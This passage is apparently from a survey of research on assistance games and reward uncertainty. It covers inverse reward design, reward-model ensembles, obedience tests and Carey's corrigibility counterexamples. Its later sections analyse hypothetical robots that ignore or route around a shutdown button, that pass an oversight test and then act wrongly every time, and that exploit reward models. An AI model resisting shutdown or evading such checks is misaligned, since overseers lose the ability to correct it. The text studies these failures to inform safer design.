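This is a real advance on a single prior, because a partial description can be true when every detailed one is false. Whether it leads to deference depends on the limits of the set. Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −20, the designers are sure only that the probability of −20 is at most m, and the person is right at least 90% of the time. The lowest expected values are

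- 10 − 30m for acting;
- 9 − 11m for deferring;
- 0 for switching off.

The machine acts if m is below about 5%, defers if m is between 5% and 82%, and switches off if m is higher. At m = 50%, acting is worth −5 and deferring is worth 3.5. The designers do not need to know the exact probability of a disaster, because a wide range of limits produces deference. But if the set also allows for a person who is right only half the time, deferring at m = 50% is worth −2.5 and the machine switches off. Deference therefore still requires a firm assumption about people, as in the original off-switch game.

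The set must also contain the truth, so the problem of misspecification returns in a milder form. Designers can make the set wide enough to be safe from almost any omission, but the guarantee becomes weaker as the set grows. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that decision makers who allow for too many kinds of error may find little of value to say about the decision. A set that included every possible preference and every possible relation between preferences and behaviour would guarantee only the worst outcome whether the machine acted or asked, so the machine would switch itself off.

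## Simulations with wide and flexible priors

Simulations since 2011 show that a machine with a flexible prior can learn preferences that no weighted sum of features could express. If it also plans cautiously, it can avoid dangers that its designers forgot to mention. But the designers limit this flexibility, for example by choosing which measurements the machine receives or which goals it practises on. When researchers looked at behaviour far from a machine's training data, they found errors that all of its hypotheses shared.

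### A kernel in place of a feature list

Early inverse reinforcement learning methods usually assumed that a person's reward was a weighted sum of features. Such a sum cannot describe a driver who likes to go fast except near police cars, because it gives speed the same weight everywhere. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) tested a more flexible prior on a simulated highway, where the driver avoids going faster than speed 2 near police cars.

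They replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Under this prior, the rewards of any set of situations have a joint normal distribution, and a formula called a kernel gives the covariance between them. A common kernel is

k(x, x′) = exp(−½ Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)² / ℓᵢ²).

Here x and x′ are two situations, xᵢ is one input, such as speed, and ℓᵢ is how far that input must change before the two rewards become largely unrelated. If ℓᵢ is very large, the input hardly matters. Levine and colleagues' method uses the demonstrations to learn how relevant each input is.

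Suppose speed is the only input, ℓ = 1, and every reward starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the machine learns that speed 2 has a reward of exactly 1, its estimate for speed 3 becomes 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.80. Its estimate for speed 5 is 0.01, with a standard deviation of almost 1. The machine stays uncertain about situations unlike those it has seen, which favors deference. At speed 5, the expected reward is about 0.01 for acting and about 0.40 for deferring to a rational person.

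The machine observes behaviour but not rewards, so Levine and colleagues choose a set of points in the input space, often the situations that the demonstrator visited, and treat the rewards there as unknowns. They then look for rewards that are probable under the Gaussian process and make the demonstrations probable. The method uses the average prediction from these points as its reward function. This gives a richer estimate than a weighted sum, but it doesn't provide the uncertainty that a deferring machine would need.

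Over any bounded range of inputs, the kernel above gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every continuous function. The prior therefore no longer restricts the form of the reward function, but the choice of inputs still does. If the designers leave police cars out of the inputs, driving fast near one and driving fast on an empty road look identical to the machine. The kernel makes their rewards perfectly correlated, so a machine that learns that speeding on empty roads is good will infer with equal confidence that speeding past the police is good, and no evidence can lead it to value the two differently. Using raw camera images as inputs would not solve this, because the designers would still have to choose how the kernel measures similarity between images. A pixel-by-pixel comparison would treat the addition of a distant police car as a very small change.

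Recent versions learn from people's choices between two language model responses. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of measuring uncertainty in such reward models. One puts a Gaussian prior on the weights θ in the reward r = θᵀz, where z is an embedding, the list of numbers a pretrained language model uses to represent a prompt and a response. This makes r a Gaussian process that takes embeddings as inputs and has a kernel proportional to zᵀz′.

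The researchers trained the models on three datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on a standard benchmark. The Gaussian prior did best in most settings, but not all. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered most, more than the method of measuring uncertainty. Methods that keep the embedding fixed did much better when it came from a model already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs.

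### Leaving the number of reward functions open

A single Gaussian process describes one reward function, but recorded behaviour may come from several people, or from one person with different aims on different days. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that lets the number of reward functions grow with the data. After n demonstrations, the next one has probability m/(n + α) of coming from a reward function that already accounts for m of them, and probability α/(n + α) of coming from a new one. The designers choose α, and a larger value makes new reward functions more likely.

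Suppose α = 1 and a household robot attributes six of ten demonstrations to tidying and four to cooking. The next demonstration then has a prior probability of 6/11 of being tidying, 4/11 of being cooking and 1/11 of being something new. It turns out to be someone watering the plants. If this behaviour has a probability of 0.01 under each of the old reward functions and 0.3 on average under a new one, the posterior probability of a new reward function is

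0.3 / (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.01 + 0.3) = 75%.

The term α/(n + α) plays the same role as τ, the prior probability of a catch-all hypothesis. Unlike a catch-all, the Dirichlet process also supplies a likelihood, because it draws new reward functions from a base distribution that the designers specify. This lets the robot learn what the new reward function is. But the process can only draw reward functions that the base distribution includes. If they are all weighted sums of features for clutter and food, none of them will explain why someone waters the plants.

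Choi and Kim found that their method outperformed earlier ones in experiments. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Michini and How (2012) used a similar prior to split one set of demonstrations into groups, each with a much simpler reward function. This avoids a computationally intensive search for a single complicated reward function that explains all the demonstrations. However, simple reward functions can reward means as if they were ends. If a person fetches their car keys and drives to work, "reach the keys" and "reach the office" predict the trip well, but a robot that treated the first as a goal in itself might keep fetching the keys for someone who had decided to walk.

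A year later, Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to features. Their method joins simple features with "and" to build composite ones, such as "fast and near a police car". Thirty yes-or-no features allow over a billion such combinations, and a weighted sum of all of them can represent any reward function of those thirty features. The reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of the simple features, but the designers still have to supply those features.

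### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function usually has particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β · V).

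V is the value, measured by the intended reward, of the robot's behavior in training when it follows the written reward, and β measures the designer's skill. Two intended rewards that differ only in how they value something absent from the training environment have the same likelihood, so the robot stays as uncertain about that thing as it was under its prior.

Suppose a designer trains a robot on maps without lava, so its belief about the value of a lava square stays uniform between −10 and 10. On a new map, a shortcut across one lava square saves steps worth 4. The lava has an average value of zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, planning with expected rewards ignores the uncertainty that their method preserves. Their robot instead samples reward functions from its posterior and chooses the path with the best worst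 case. The worst case for the shortcut is −10 + 4 = −6, so the robot goes round.

The same belief would also give a machine a reason to ask a person before taking the shortcut. The shortcut's total value is uniform between −6 and 14, so a rational person would approve it 70% of the time, and an approved shortcut would be worth 7 on average. Asking is therefore worth 4.9 (70% of 7), compared with 4 for taking the shortcut without asking. A cautious robot that never asks also misses good things. The researchers note that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and they expect that having the robot ask the designer follow-up questions will be an important next step.

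They tested the method on grid maps where a robot had to reach a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, in four versions of the task:

- The robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava.
- Two sensors agreed about every terrain in training, but on the test maps one of them identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass.
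- The robot received 50 noisy measurements of each square, none of which stood for lava. The designer fitted a written reward to 1,000 samples of the familiar terrains, with values of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.
- A classifier used the same measurements to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and the designer attached the rewards to the labels.

In the first two versions, the cautious robot reliably avoided these dangers and did much better than one that followed the written reward literally. The third version gave similar results, which is encouraging because the designer had neither mentioned lava nor built a feature for it. All methods did much worse in the fourth version, where the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

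The robot therefore doesn't need a feature named "lava", but its inputs must distinguish lava from familiar terrain in a way that its reward functions can use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method would probably fail if the robot saw only colours. Suppose the target is yellow (red plus green), grass is green and lava is red. If a weighted sum of the red and green values gives the target +1 and grass −0.2, it must give lava +1.2. Every reward function that fits the familiar terrains then rates lava above the target, so planning for the worst case doesn't steer the robot away from lava.

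Cautious planning also needs a baseline, because rewards have no natural zero. If the baseline is staying still, the robot moves only when moving is better under every sampled reward function. In preliminary tests, the robot did best when the baseline was its average behaviour in training. The researchers suggest this was because the test maps resembled the training maps.

### An assistance game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

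Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games with no more than about 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions that can each hold one of ten block types, including air. Only the person can see the plan for the house. Both players gain a point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and both lose a point for each mistake.

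No computer could list all these goals with their probabilities. A neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and outputs ten probabilities for each position, one for each block type. It also predicts the person's next action. The assistant then uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves and favours those that lead to high rewards. In each simulation, it samples the person's actions from its predictions and averages the reward over its beliefs about the plan. If it assigns a 70% probability to a position needing a plank and 30% to the position staying empty, placing a plank is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. At 40%, it would be worth −0.2, so the assistant has reason to wait. In one example, the assistant built the walls too high, and after the person removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

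In the first simulations, a model of a person working alone completed 71% of the house in about 200 building actions. With AssistanceZero, the same model took 158 actions and the pair completed 80%, with the assistant contributing 27 percentage points. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method built at most 7%, even after extensive tuning. The researchers think this method failed because the assistant had to learn to predict the plan and to act on its predictions at the same time, from very noisy rewards.

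Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0.

The quality of the human model mattered even with such a large goal space. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight different human models and tested each assistant with all eight. Two of the models assumed that people build almost optimally, and these models completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. The assistants trained with these two models did worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of real players.

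The goal prior came from houses that participants in an earlier project, CraftAssist, had built however they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank many of the larger houses to fit the grid and divided the collection into training and test sets. The assistant had never seen the test houses, but they came from the same source as its prior. The people in the study also built houses from this test set, not their own designs. The experiment is strong evidence that a machine can learn and plan with a very large hypothesis space. It does not test what happens when someone wants to build something other than a house, such as a bridge, and the hypothesis space cannot represent a person's preference for building part of the house, such as the roof, without help.

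Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language-model assistants in a similar way, using a large collection of task descriptions as the possible goals. Whoever compiled the collection would largely determine the prior.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models usually train a reward model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, and then train the assistant to score highly on it. An ensemble of reward models can serve as a rough substitute for a wide prior. Each member is one hypothesis about what people want, and disagreement among the members measures uncertainty.

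In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how well this works. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then made five reward models from each. On familiar data, all 25 were about equally accurate. But when reward models from different pretraining runs chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

This disagreement made ensembles useful. In a summarisation task, the researchers used reward models to score many candidate summaries, then compared the highest-scoring one with a summary from the original model. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five that shared their pretraining and 90% with an ensemble of five pretrained separately. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller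 models' errors. A separate language model also preferred the ensembles' choices.

The ensembles still shared errors, and training an assistant against them made these errors worse. In one set of human preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. In the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length. When the researchers trained a model for factual accuracy instead, its summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. The ensembles could not prevent these changes because all their members rewarded them.

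Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all their members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They recommend methods that explicitly account for this distance. A Gaussian process with the kernel described earlier does this, but it can only measure distance in terms of its inputs.

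Later theory explains why adding reward models to an ensemble doesn't solve the problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) considers an assistant trained on the average of n reward models drawn independently from the same process. As n grows, its performance approaches that of an assistant trained on the average of all the reward models the process could produce, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the average over all possible models is biased, enlarging the ensemble doesn't remove the bias.

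Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much members with correlated errors are worth. If J members have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members would. In one of their tests, four reward models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of members would be worth only about 1.8.

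They also prove that the members' scores cannot reveal an error that all the members share. Suppose every member gives an answer 8 points. The answer may be worth 8, or it may be worth 3 with every member overrating it by 5. In both cases the scores are the same and the members agree.

Ensembles can still help a little. In another test, Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Choosing by the models' average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single reward models did on average. More cautious rules, such as choosing by the lowest score, were not clearly better than using the average score. Worst-case planning avoided lava because some of the sampled reward functions penalised it, but it cannot avoid an error shared by every member of the ensemble.

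*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that predict how a robot will move. It examines an ensemble of five models that share 89% of their parameters. When five separately trained models replaced them, disagreement between the models became about twice as good a guide to the size of the error. Even then, disagreement could not measure errors that came from the limits of the whole class of models.

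### What a wide prior costs

A wide prior needs more data. Suppose each input ranges from 0 to 10 and a Gaussian process gives little information about situations more than about one unit from its data. It then needs roughly 10 well-placed observations with one input, 100 with two and a million with six, whereas a weighted sum of six features has only six unknown weights. Adding an unnecessary input therefore greatly increases the data needed, but no amount of data can make up for a missing input.

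If all 10⁴⁰⁰ goals in the Minecraft game were equally probable, the assistant would need at least 1,329 yes-or-no answers to identify the right one. By comparison, one model of a person built 90% of a house alone in about 245 actions. The assistant would also learn almost nothing about the other blocks from seeing one. AssistanceZero can help early because its prior strongly favours arrangements that look like the houses in its training data. This prior also makes it slower to help someone with an unusual goal, and it may make more mistakes before it learns what that person wants.

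Computation is harder too. Exact calculations with a Gaussian process take time proportional to the cube of the number of observations, so ten times the data takes a thousand times as long. Inverse reinforcement learning often has to solve a planning problem for each reward function it considers. In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012), Levine and Koltun addressed this by approximating the reward only near the demonstrated behaviour, because full planning was impractical in large continuous environments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe planning as a bottleneck for inverse reward design.

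Designers can save computation by letting hypotheses share parts, but the hypotheses then tend to make more similar errors. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten separate reward models take up about 90 gigabytes. Ten that share a frozen language model and differ only in their final layer take up 9.34 gigabytes, about as much as a single model. But all ten lack anything that the shared model fails to represent.

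Finding such an omission requires evidence from outside the ensemble, and can require a lot of it. Afrin and Shihab developed a test that uses two outside measures of quality to put an upper limit on an ensemble's error. They tried it on mathematics problems, which have exact answers to check against, unlike most of what people want from an assistant. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise one would take about 100,000 pairs.

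## A simulated test for missing features and a counterexample to it

A robot that takes orders has a source of evidence from outside its own model, because a person may give an order that the model cannot explain. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, used such orders to test whether a robot's hypothesis space leaves out something the person cares about, and the test worked in their simulations. A year later, Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, described a robot that passes the test perfectly and then does the wrong thing every time. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.)

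### What a robot gains by disobeying

In Milli and colleagues' game, the person orders one of several actions in each round, and the robot either obeys or does something else. An action a is worth θᵀφ(a), a weighted sum in which φ(a) lists the action's features and θ lists how much the person values each one. Only the person knows θ. What happens in one round does not affect the next, so the robot has no reason to experiment. Most of the simulations use 10 actions and 10 features, with θ and the features drawn at random from normal distributions. The person is noisily rational and, by a rough calculation, orders the best of the ten actions only about half the time.

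The researchers track two quantities. If o is the person's order and a is what the robot does,

- obedience is P(a = o), the probability that the robot follows the order;
- autonomy advantage is E[R(a) − R(o)], the average reward the robot earns beyond what following the order would have earned.

A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot can do better than the person's orders only by sometimes disobeying them. If a robot's prior and human model are correct, acting on its average estimate of θ never does worse, in expectation, than always obeying. The two policies choose the same actions only when the person is perfectly rational. In that case, every θ that fits the orders so far also makes the latest order the best action.

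As the robot learns θ, it comes to follow only optimal orders, so its obedience falls to about one half in this game. This drop in obedience is the harmless form of fully updated deference. An erratic person has more to gain from such a robot in the long run but has to wait longer, because their orders reveal less about θ.

### Surplus and missing features

Milli and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong set of features. The robot in these simulations uses maximum likelihood, which means it ignores its prior and picks the θ that makes the person's orders so far most probable.

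A robot with surplus features still does better than one that always obeys. It eventually gains as much as a robot with the correct features, because it can learn that the irrelevant ones have zero weight. Until then, it is more obedient than it would be with the correct features. A robot with missing features is less obedient than it should be, and its autonomy advantage can be negative, meaning the person would be better off with a robot that always obeyed.

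This happens because a robot that acts on an estimate of θ can follow an order only if some θ makes the ordered action the best one available. Milli and colleagues call such an order undominated. In their example, three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Any weights θ that make the second action better than the first also make the third better than the second, so the robot will never follow an order to take the second.

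A robot with few features finds many orders inexplicable in this way. With one feature, only the actions that have the most and the least of it can be best, so the robot can explain two of the ten possible orders. Each extra feature gives it another way to explain an order. With randomly drawn features, the average number it can explain rises to about 5.5 with two features, 8.2 with three, and all ten with nine.

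Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features. This supports the first repair, a wider hypothesis space, but the conditions are favourable because the simulated person really is noisily rational and the surplus features are unrelated to the reward. Skalse and Abate's results suggest that extra hypotheses can do harm when the model of the human is wrong.

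Here the maximum-likelihood robot makes the same choices even if it misjudges β, the person's reliability, because it still ranks the actions in the same order. A Bayesian robot's choices can change, because its prior makes some sizes of weights more likely than others and β affects how far the person's orders can outweigh that prior. The maximum-likelihood robot can still go wrong if the person's mistakes follow a pattern that no value of β describes.

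### How the test works

The test has four steps.

1. For the first B rounds, the robot obeys every order.
2. It takes each of these orders separately, as if it were the first it had ever received, and finds the maximum-likelihood θ for that order alone. It then checks whether the best action under this θ is the one the person ordered.
3. After B rounds, it calculates the share of orders that matched. If the share is below 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerance that the designers choose, the robot concludes that its features are probably inadequate and obeys every order from then on.
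4. Otherwise, it starts to act on the θ it has estimated from all the orders so far.

The rule relies on a property of maximum likelihood. If some θ makes the ordered action the best, scaling θ up makes the order more probable, with the probability approaching 1. The maximum-likelihood robot will therefore choose a θ under which the order is the best action, and will follow it. (Because the probability never reaches 1, designers have to cap the size of θ at some large number.) If the robot would not follow a first order, the only possible reason is that no θ in its hypothesis space makes that order the best action.

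Other estimators lack this property. A robot that uses the mean or mode of its posterior over θ may reject a sensible first order because its prior favors a different action. A mismatch could then reflect the prior rather than the features. Milli and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood robot follows the first order whenever some robot that acts on an estimate of θ would. They do not know of a similarly simple check for the Bayesian robot, although that robot does best when its model is correct.

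Bayes' rule compares the listed hypotheses only with one another. The test makes up for this weakness by having the robot check whether any of them explains an order, as later robots do when they estimate their situational confidence.

In the simulation, the robot obeyed for B = 10 rounds before it applied the rule. With missing features, it earned more than a maximum-likelihood robot that did not run the test. With no features missing, the two did equally well.

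Milli and colleagues also describe a simpler precaution, in which the robot follows orders blindly with a probability that shrinks to zero over time. The robot still reaches the maximum autonomy advantage if its model is correct, but if the model is wrong, the precaution only delays the harm, because the robot never checks whether it should have stayed obedient.

### How much ten orders can reveal

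The geometry behind the test also limits what it can detect. A robot with nine of the ten features can find weights that make any of the ten actions the best, so it matches every order, and the test cannot detect the missing feature at any value of B. Even a robot with only three features can explain about 82% of the actions, and probably more of the orders, since people tend to order actions with extreme features. Mismatches would become common only if the robot lacked most of the ten features, so the test can miss a single important one, such as the presence of lava or a police car.

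The test is more sensitive when the person has many more actions than the robot has features, because more of the possible orders are then dominated. But the person will also give some dominated orders by mistake, so even a robot with the right features will fail to match some orders. Designers have to decide how many mismatches to tolerate.

Suppose, for illustration, that a robot with a correct model matches 99% of orders and one with a deficient model matches 90%. The deficient robot has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting through ten orders without a mismatch, and it takes 44 orders to bring that chance below 1%. Over 44 orders, a rule that flags a robot after any mismatch would wrongly flag the correct robot with probability 1 − 0.99⁴⁴, or 36%. Allowing up to four mismatches brings both error rates below 1%, but requires 120 orders.

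A household robot could collect 120 orders in a few weeks, but they may not be the orders needed to reveal a missing feature. The robot runs the test only once, at the end of the trial period, so a feature that never mattered during that period can't cause a mismatch. For example, if a person drives only on empty roads for the first 120 trips, the robot gets no sign that it is missing anything about police cars. Designers could have the robot repeat the test, but each repetition brings another chance of a false alarm. Under the rule, a false alarm makes the robot follow an erratic person's orders permanently.

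Also, obedience is a safe response to a failed test only because the person in this game gives an order in every round. A robot that works alone has to decide when to ask for an order, and the theorems on help-seeking are about that decision.

### A sign error that makes the off switch useless

Carey asks what a shutdown button is worth if the designers have made a mistake in the robot's program. In his games, the person's preference θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so it gains 2 if θ = 0 and loses 50 if θ = 1. A safe action is worth 1. The robot doesn't know θ but learns about it from the person's orders, and it correctly considers the person very reliable. There is a 10% chance, however, that the designers made a sign error and gave the robot the formula 2 + 52θ.

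A robot with the wrong formula expects the risky action to be worth 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing that the person reveals about θ will change its choice. The sign error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and the person then loses 50. Even if the person gives the best possible orders, the game is worth

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

on average. The person would do better not to use the robot at all.

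Suppose the designers add a button that the person can press partway through the risky course, and let the robot decide whether to comply. Shutting down is worth zero, and the faulty robot still expects 2 or 54 from continuing, so it ignores the button. It behaves like the machine that believed an action was worth +4 or +10, but the cause is different. This robot's prior gives the true θ a probability of one half, but its formula for turning θ into reward is wrong, so a wider prior over θ would not help.

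Carey goes through several ways to patch the design:

- The designers can program the robot to shut down whenever the person tells it to. The person can then order the safe action and press the button if the robot takes the risky one anyway. This yields 1 from a sound robot and zero from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.
- If there is a way round the button, the patch fails. The faulty robot knows that the person might press the button, so it takes the other route, and the person can lose 50 again.
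- The designers can give the robot a reward of 100 for shutting down. Sound and faulty robots then both head for the button and switch themselves off, which makes the game worth zero.
- They can pay the robot exactly what it expected to earn by continuing, an idea known as utility indifference. Trivial considerations then decide the outcome. If going round the button costs 0.01, the faulty robot lets the person stop it. If going round gains 0.01, perhaps because the robot can reuse the button's parts, it avoids the button.

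Carey chose these probabilities and payoffs to make his point, so they are not evidence of how often such errors happen, but they do show that misspecification is worse than some other departures from the original off-switch game. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an online essay, shows that small changes to the game can make a robot disobey a shutdown instruction, such as adding more rounds, letting the person make mistakes or having a game in which giving feedback lowers the payoff. For example, if the person rejects the robot's first proposal in a game of 100 rounds and tells it to shut down, the robot stays on so that it can propose something else. But it does not carry out the rejected proposal, and it has no reason to stay on if the person can answer "wait" as well as "shut down". The disobedient robots in the essay mostly pause or ask for more information, whereas Carey's robot goes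 ahead and does the damage because it is mistaken about what is good.

### A robot that passes the test

Carey's objection to the test for missing features uses the example of a robot whose model treats two different actions as one. In each round, the person chooses the better of the two, but when the robot chooses this action itself, it always performs the worse one. During the trial period, the robot correctly predicts the person's order every time. It therefore passes the test perfectly, begins to act for itself and performs the worse action in every round from then on.

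The digital assistant that treats "hotel booked" as one outcome could fail in the same way. Suppose its customer orders ten refundable bookings. The assistant records ten orders to book a hotel and can explain all of them, so it passes the test. It then books rooms by itself and makes every booking non-refundable. A trial of 120 or 10,000 orders would not change the result, because the assistant could explain every order. Surplus features would help only if one of them distinguished the two kinds of booking. Carey notes that if the better action is shutting down, a harmful robot of this kind could pass the test and then ignore shutdown instructions permanently.

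The example works only if, during the trial, the person's orders reach the robot's motors, or the hotel's booking page, without passing through the faulty category. Designers could change this so that the assistant carried out orders in the same way as its own decisions. The customer would then receive a non-refundable booking on the first day and could complain. Designers could therefore catch this error by letting the robot act by itself under supervision and asking the person to judge the results. That would be a different test, since Milli and colleagues' robot observes only orders, not the person's opinion of the outcome.

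The objection applies to more than confused actions. A robot that tests its model against a person's orders has to describe those orders in its own terms, so it cannot notice a distinction that its description leaves out. The test also cannot reveal a wrong model of the human that explains the orders as well as the right one does. A robot that mistook a contrary person for a reliable one would find that its model fit every order, pass the test, and keep choosing the worst action.

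Russell's proposal for opening up the hypothesis space has the same weakness. As Rohin Shah explains in a newsletter about Russell's book *Human Compatible*, the machine would begin with fairly simple hypotheses and add others as the existing ones became worse at explaining the data. It might end up with a universal prior over programs. But it would add hypotheses only when it predicted poorly, and the hotel assistant predicts perfectly, so it would never add the one it lacks. Shah thinks the scheme could work in principle, but he doubts that it is computationally feasible and does not see how it would handle changing preferences. He also thinks critics are making quite a strong claim if they say nobody can write even a reasonable prior. That is a fair reply to an argument about priors alone, but it doesn't answer Carey's examples, in which the faults lie in a reward formula and in a list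 of actions.

### Whether shutdown should depend on a small module

Carey argues that a shutdown button is for when everything else has failed, so it should keep working even if the designers have made serious mistakes in the prior, the reward function or the way the robot classifies actions. He proposes a small, simple module that would watch for shutdown commands and override the rest of the system, with code that people could verify rigorously. The system would also need to have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if much of the rest were wrong.

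Carey concedes that a button can't work unless some part of the system does, but safeguards differ in how many mistakes they can withstand. This counts against the common reply that a theorem about assistance games is no worse for assuming a correct implementation, because every method fails if people implement it badly enough. In Carey's games, the person's expected payoff is at most −1.05 if the robot decides for itself whether to shut down, and at least 0.9 if the designers have hard-coded shutdown and the robot cannot avoid the button, even though the sign error is equally likely in both cases. A few lines of code are also much easier to check than a probability distribution over everything a person might want.

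The more serious difficulty with the proposal is that the robot can go round the button. In the game where it does, the shutdown code works perfectly, but the person still loses 50 because the robot never reaches the point where the code applies. The robot's incentive to avoid the button comes from the reward function, which nobody has verified. Checking the module therefore ensures that the override works, but not that the robot has an incentive to leave it alone. Carey thinks it quite feasible to describe a system that meets all his conditions within an assistance game, but he does not construct one or solve the problem with utility indifference.

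### Safety terms that outrank the learned reward

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to supply the missing incentives by keeping safety apart from the task. His assistant maximises a weighted sum of five separate terms:

1. deferring to the person;
2. keeping the off switch usable;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding irreversible effects;
5. doing the task.

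The designers set the weights far enough apart that no possible gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. This resembles the strict priority for shutdown instructions that Benavoli and colleagues propose. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a single-round off-switch game is then always to wait for the person's permission. The proof works for any task reward within known limits, so a sign error like the one in Carey's games would not stop the assistant from waiting, provided the other four terms were correct.

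In practice the assistant would have to learn the terms, so Nayebi also derives a bound for the case where they are slightly wrong. A failure means that the assistant acts or switches itself off without permission, lies, or causes an irreversible effect. Its probability is at most

C · (ε_ctrl + 4 · ε_model).

Here ε_model is the largest error in the weighted sum, ε_ctrl is how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best one, and C gets smaller as the gaps between the weights get wider.

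The terms must be very accurate for the bound to guarantee that failures are rare. Suppose the weights are 3, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.1, which meet Nayebi's conditions if the task reward lies between −1 and 1. C is then about 2.4 at best. If the assistant plans perfectly but each term can be wrong by 0.01, the weighted sum can be wrong by 0.076, and the bound on the probability of failure is 72%. Failures may be much rarer, but guaranteeing a rate below 1% would require every term to be accurate to about 0.00014. Multiplying all the weights by ten would not help, because the error in the sum would also grow tenfold.

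The bound also assumes away much of the problem of misspecification. Nayebi summarises the result in terms of mean-squared error, which developers can estimate from a sample, but the proof requires a limit on the largest error in any possible history. Suppose the learned truthfulness term scores one rare kind of lie as true, an error of 2, and such lies occur in one history in a million. The mean-squared error is then only 0.000004, but the largest error makes the bound useless. A missing feature or a confused pair of actions would typically cause this kind of error, which is negligible on average but large in the cases that matter.

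The guarantee weakens greatly over many rounds. Unless the designers artificially limit the rewards, the assistant must discount the future so heavily that each round counts for less than a third as much as the one before. The bound then more than triples with each added round, and for ten rounds it is at least 29,000 times as large as for one round.

Waiting for permission also has drawbacks. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a hypothetical household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion, and calls such a robot practically useless. A person who receives that many requests may also stop reading them. In Nayebi's example, the overseer approves everything, so an assistant that waits, tells the truth and obeys still carries out a plan worth −2 when switching off would have been worth −1.

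## Theorems and simulations on asking for help in unfamiliar situations

If a machine asks permission before every action, its overseer may start approving everything. Researchers have looked for signals that would let the machine ask only when something may be wrong. Theorems show that a machine can stay safe this way while asking less and less often, if it can reliably recognise unfamiliar situations. In simulations, machines have mostly been bad at recognising them, and it has been surprisingly hard to do better than asking for help at random.

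### What a detector can notice

A detector can look for three signs of trouble:

- an unfamiliar input, such as a camera image unlike any in the training data;
- disagreement among the machine's hypotheses, which ensembles of reward models measure;
- behaviour by the person that no hypothesis explains, which the test for missing features looks for.

A machine can be wrong about what the person wants without any of these signs. Suppose a household robot clears the kitchen table every evening and has thrown away hundreds of sheets of scribbled paper. One evening, the sheet among the plates is the only copy of a poem. The scene is familiar, and scribbled paper is rubbish under all the robot's hypotheses, so it throws the poem away. Those hypotheses fail to explain the person's behaviour only once the person starts searching the bin.

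A week later, the family takes the robot to a holiday cottage. Every image is new to the detector, so it raises alarms all evening, even though the robot is right that the family wants clean plates. Unfamiliar surroundings are therefore an imperfect sign that the robot is wrong about what people want.

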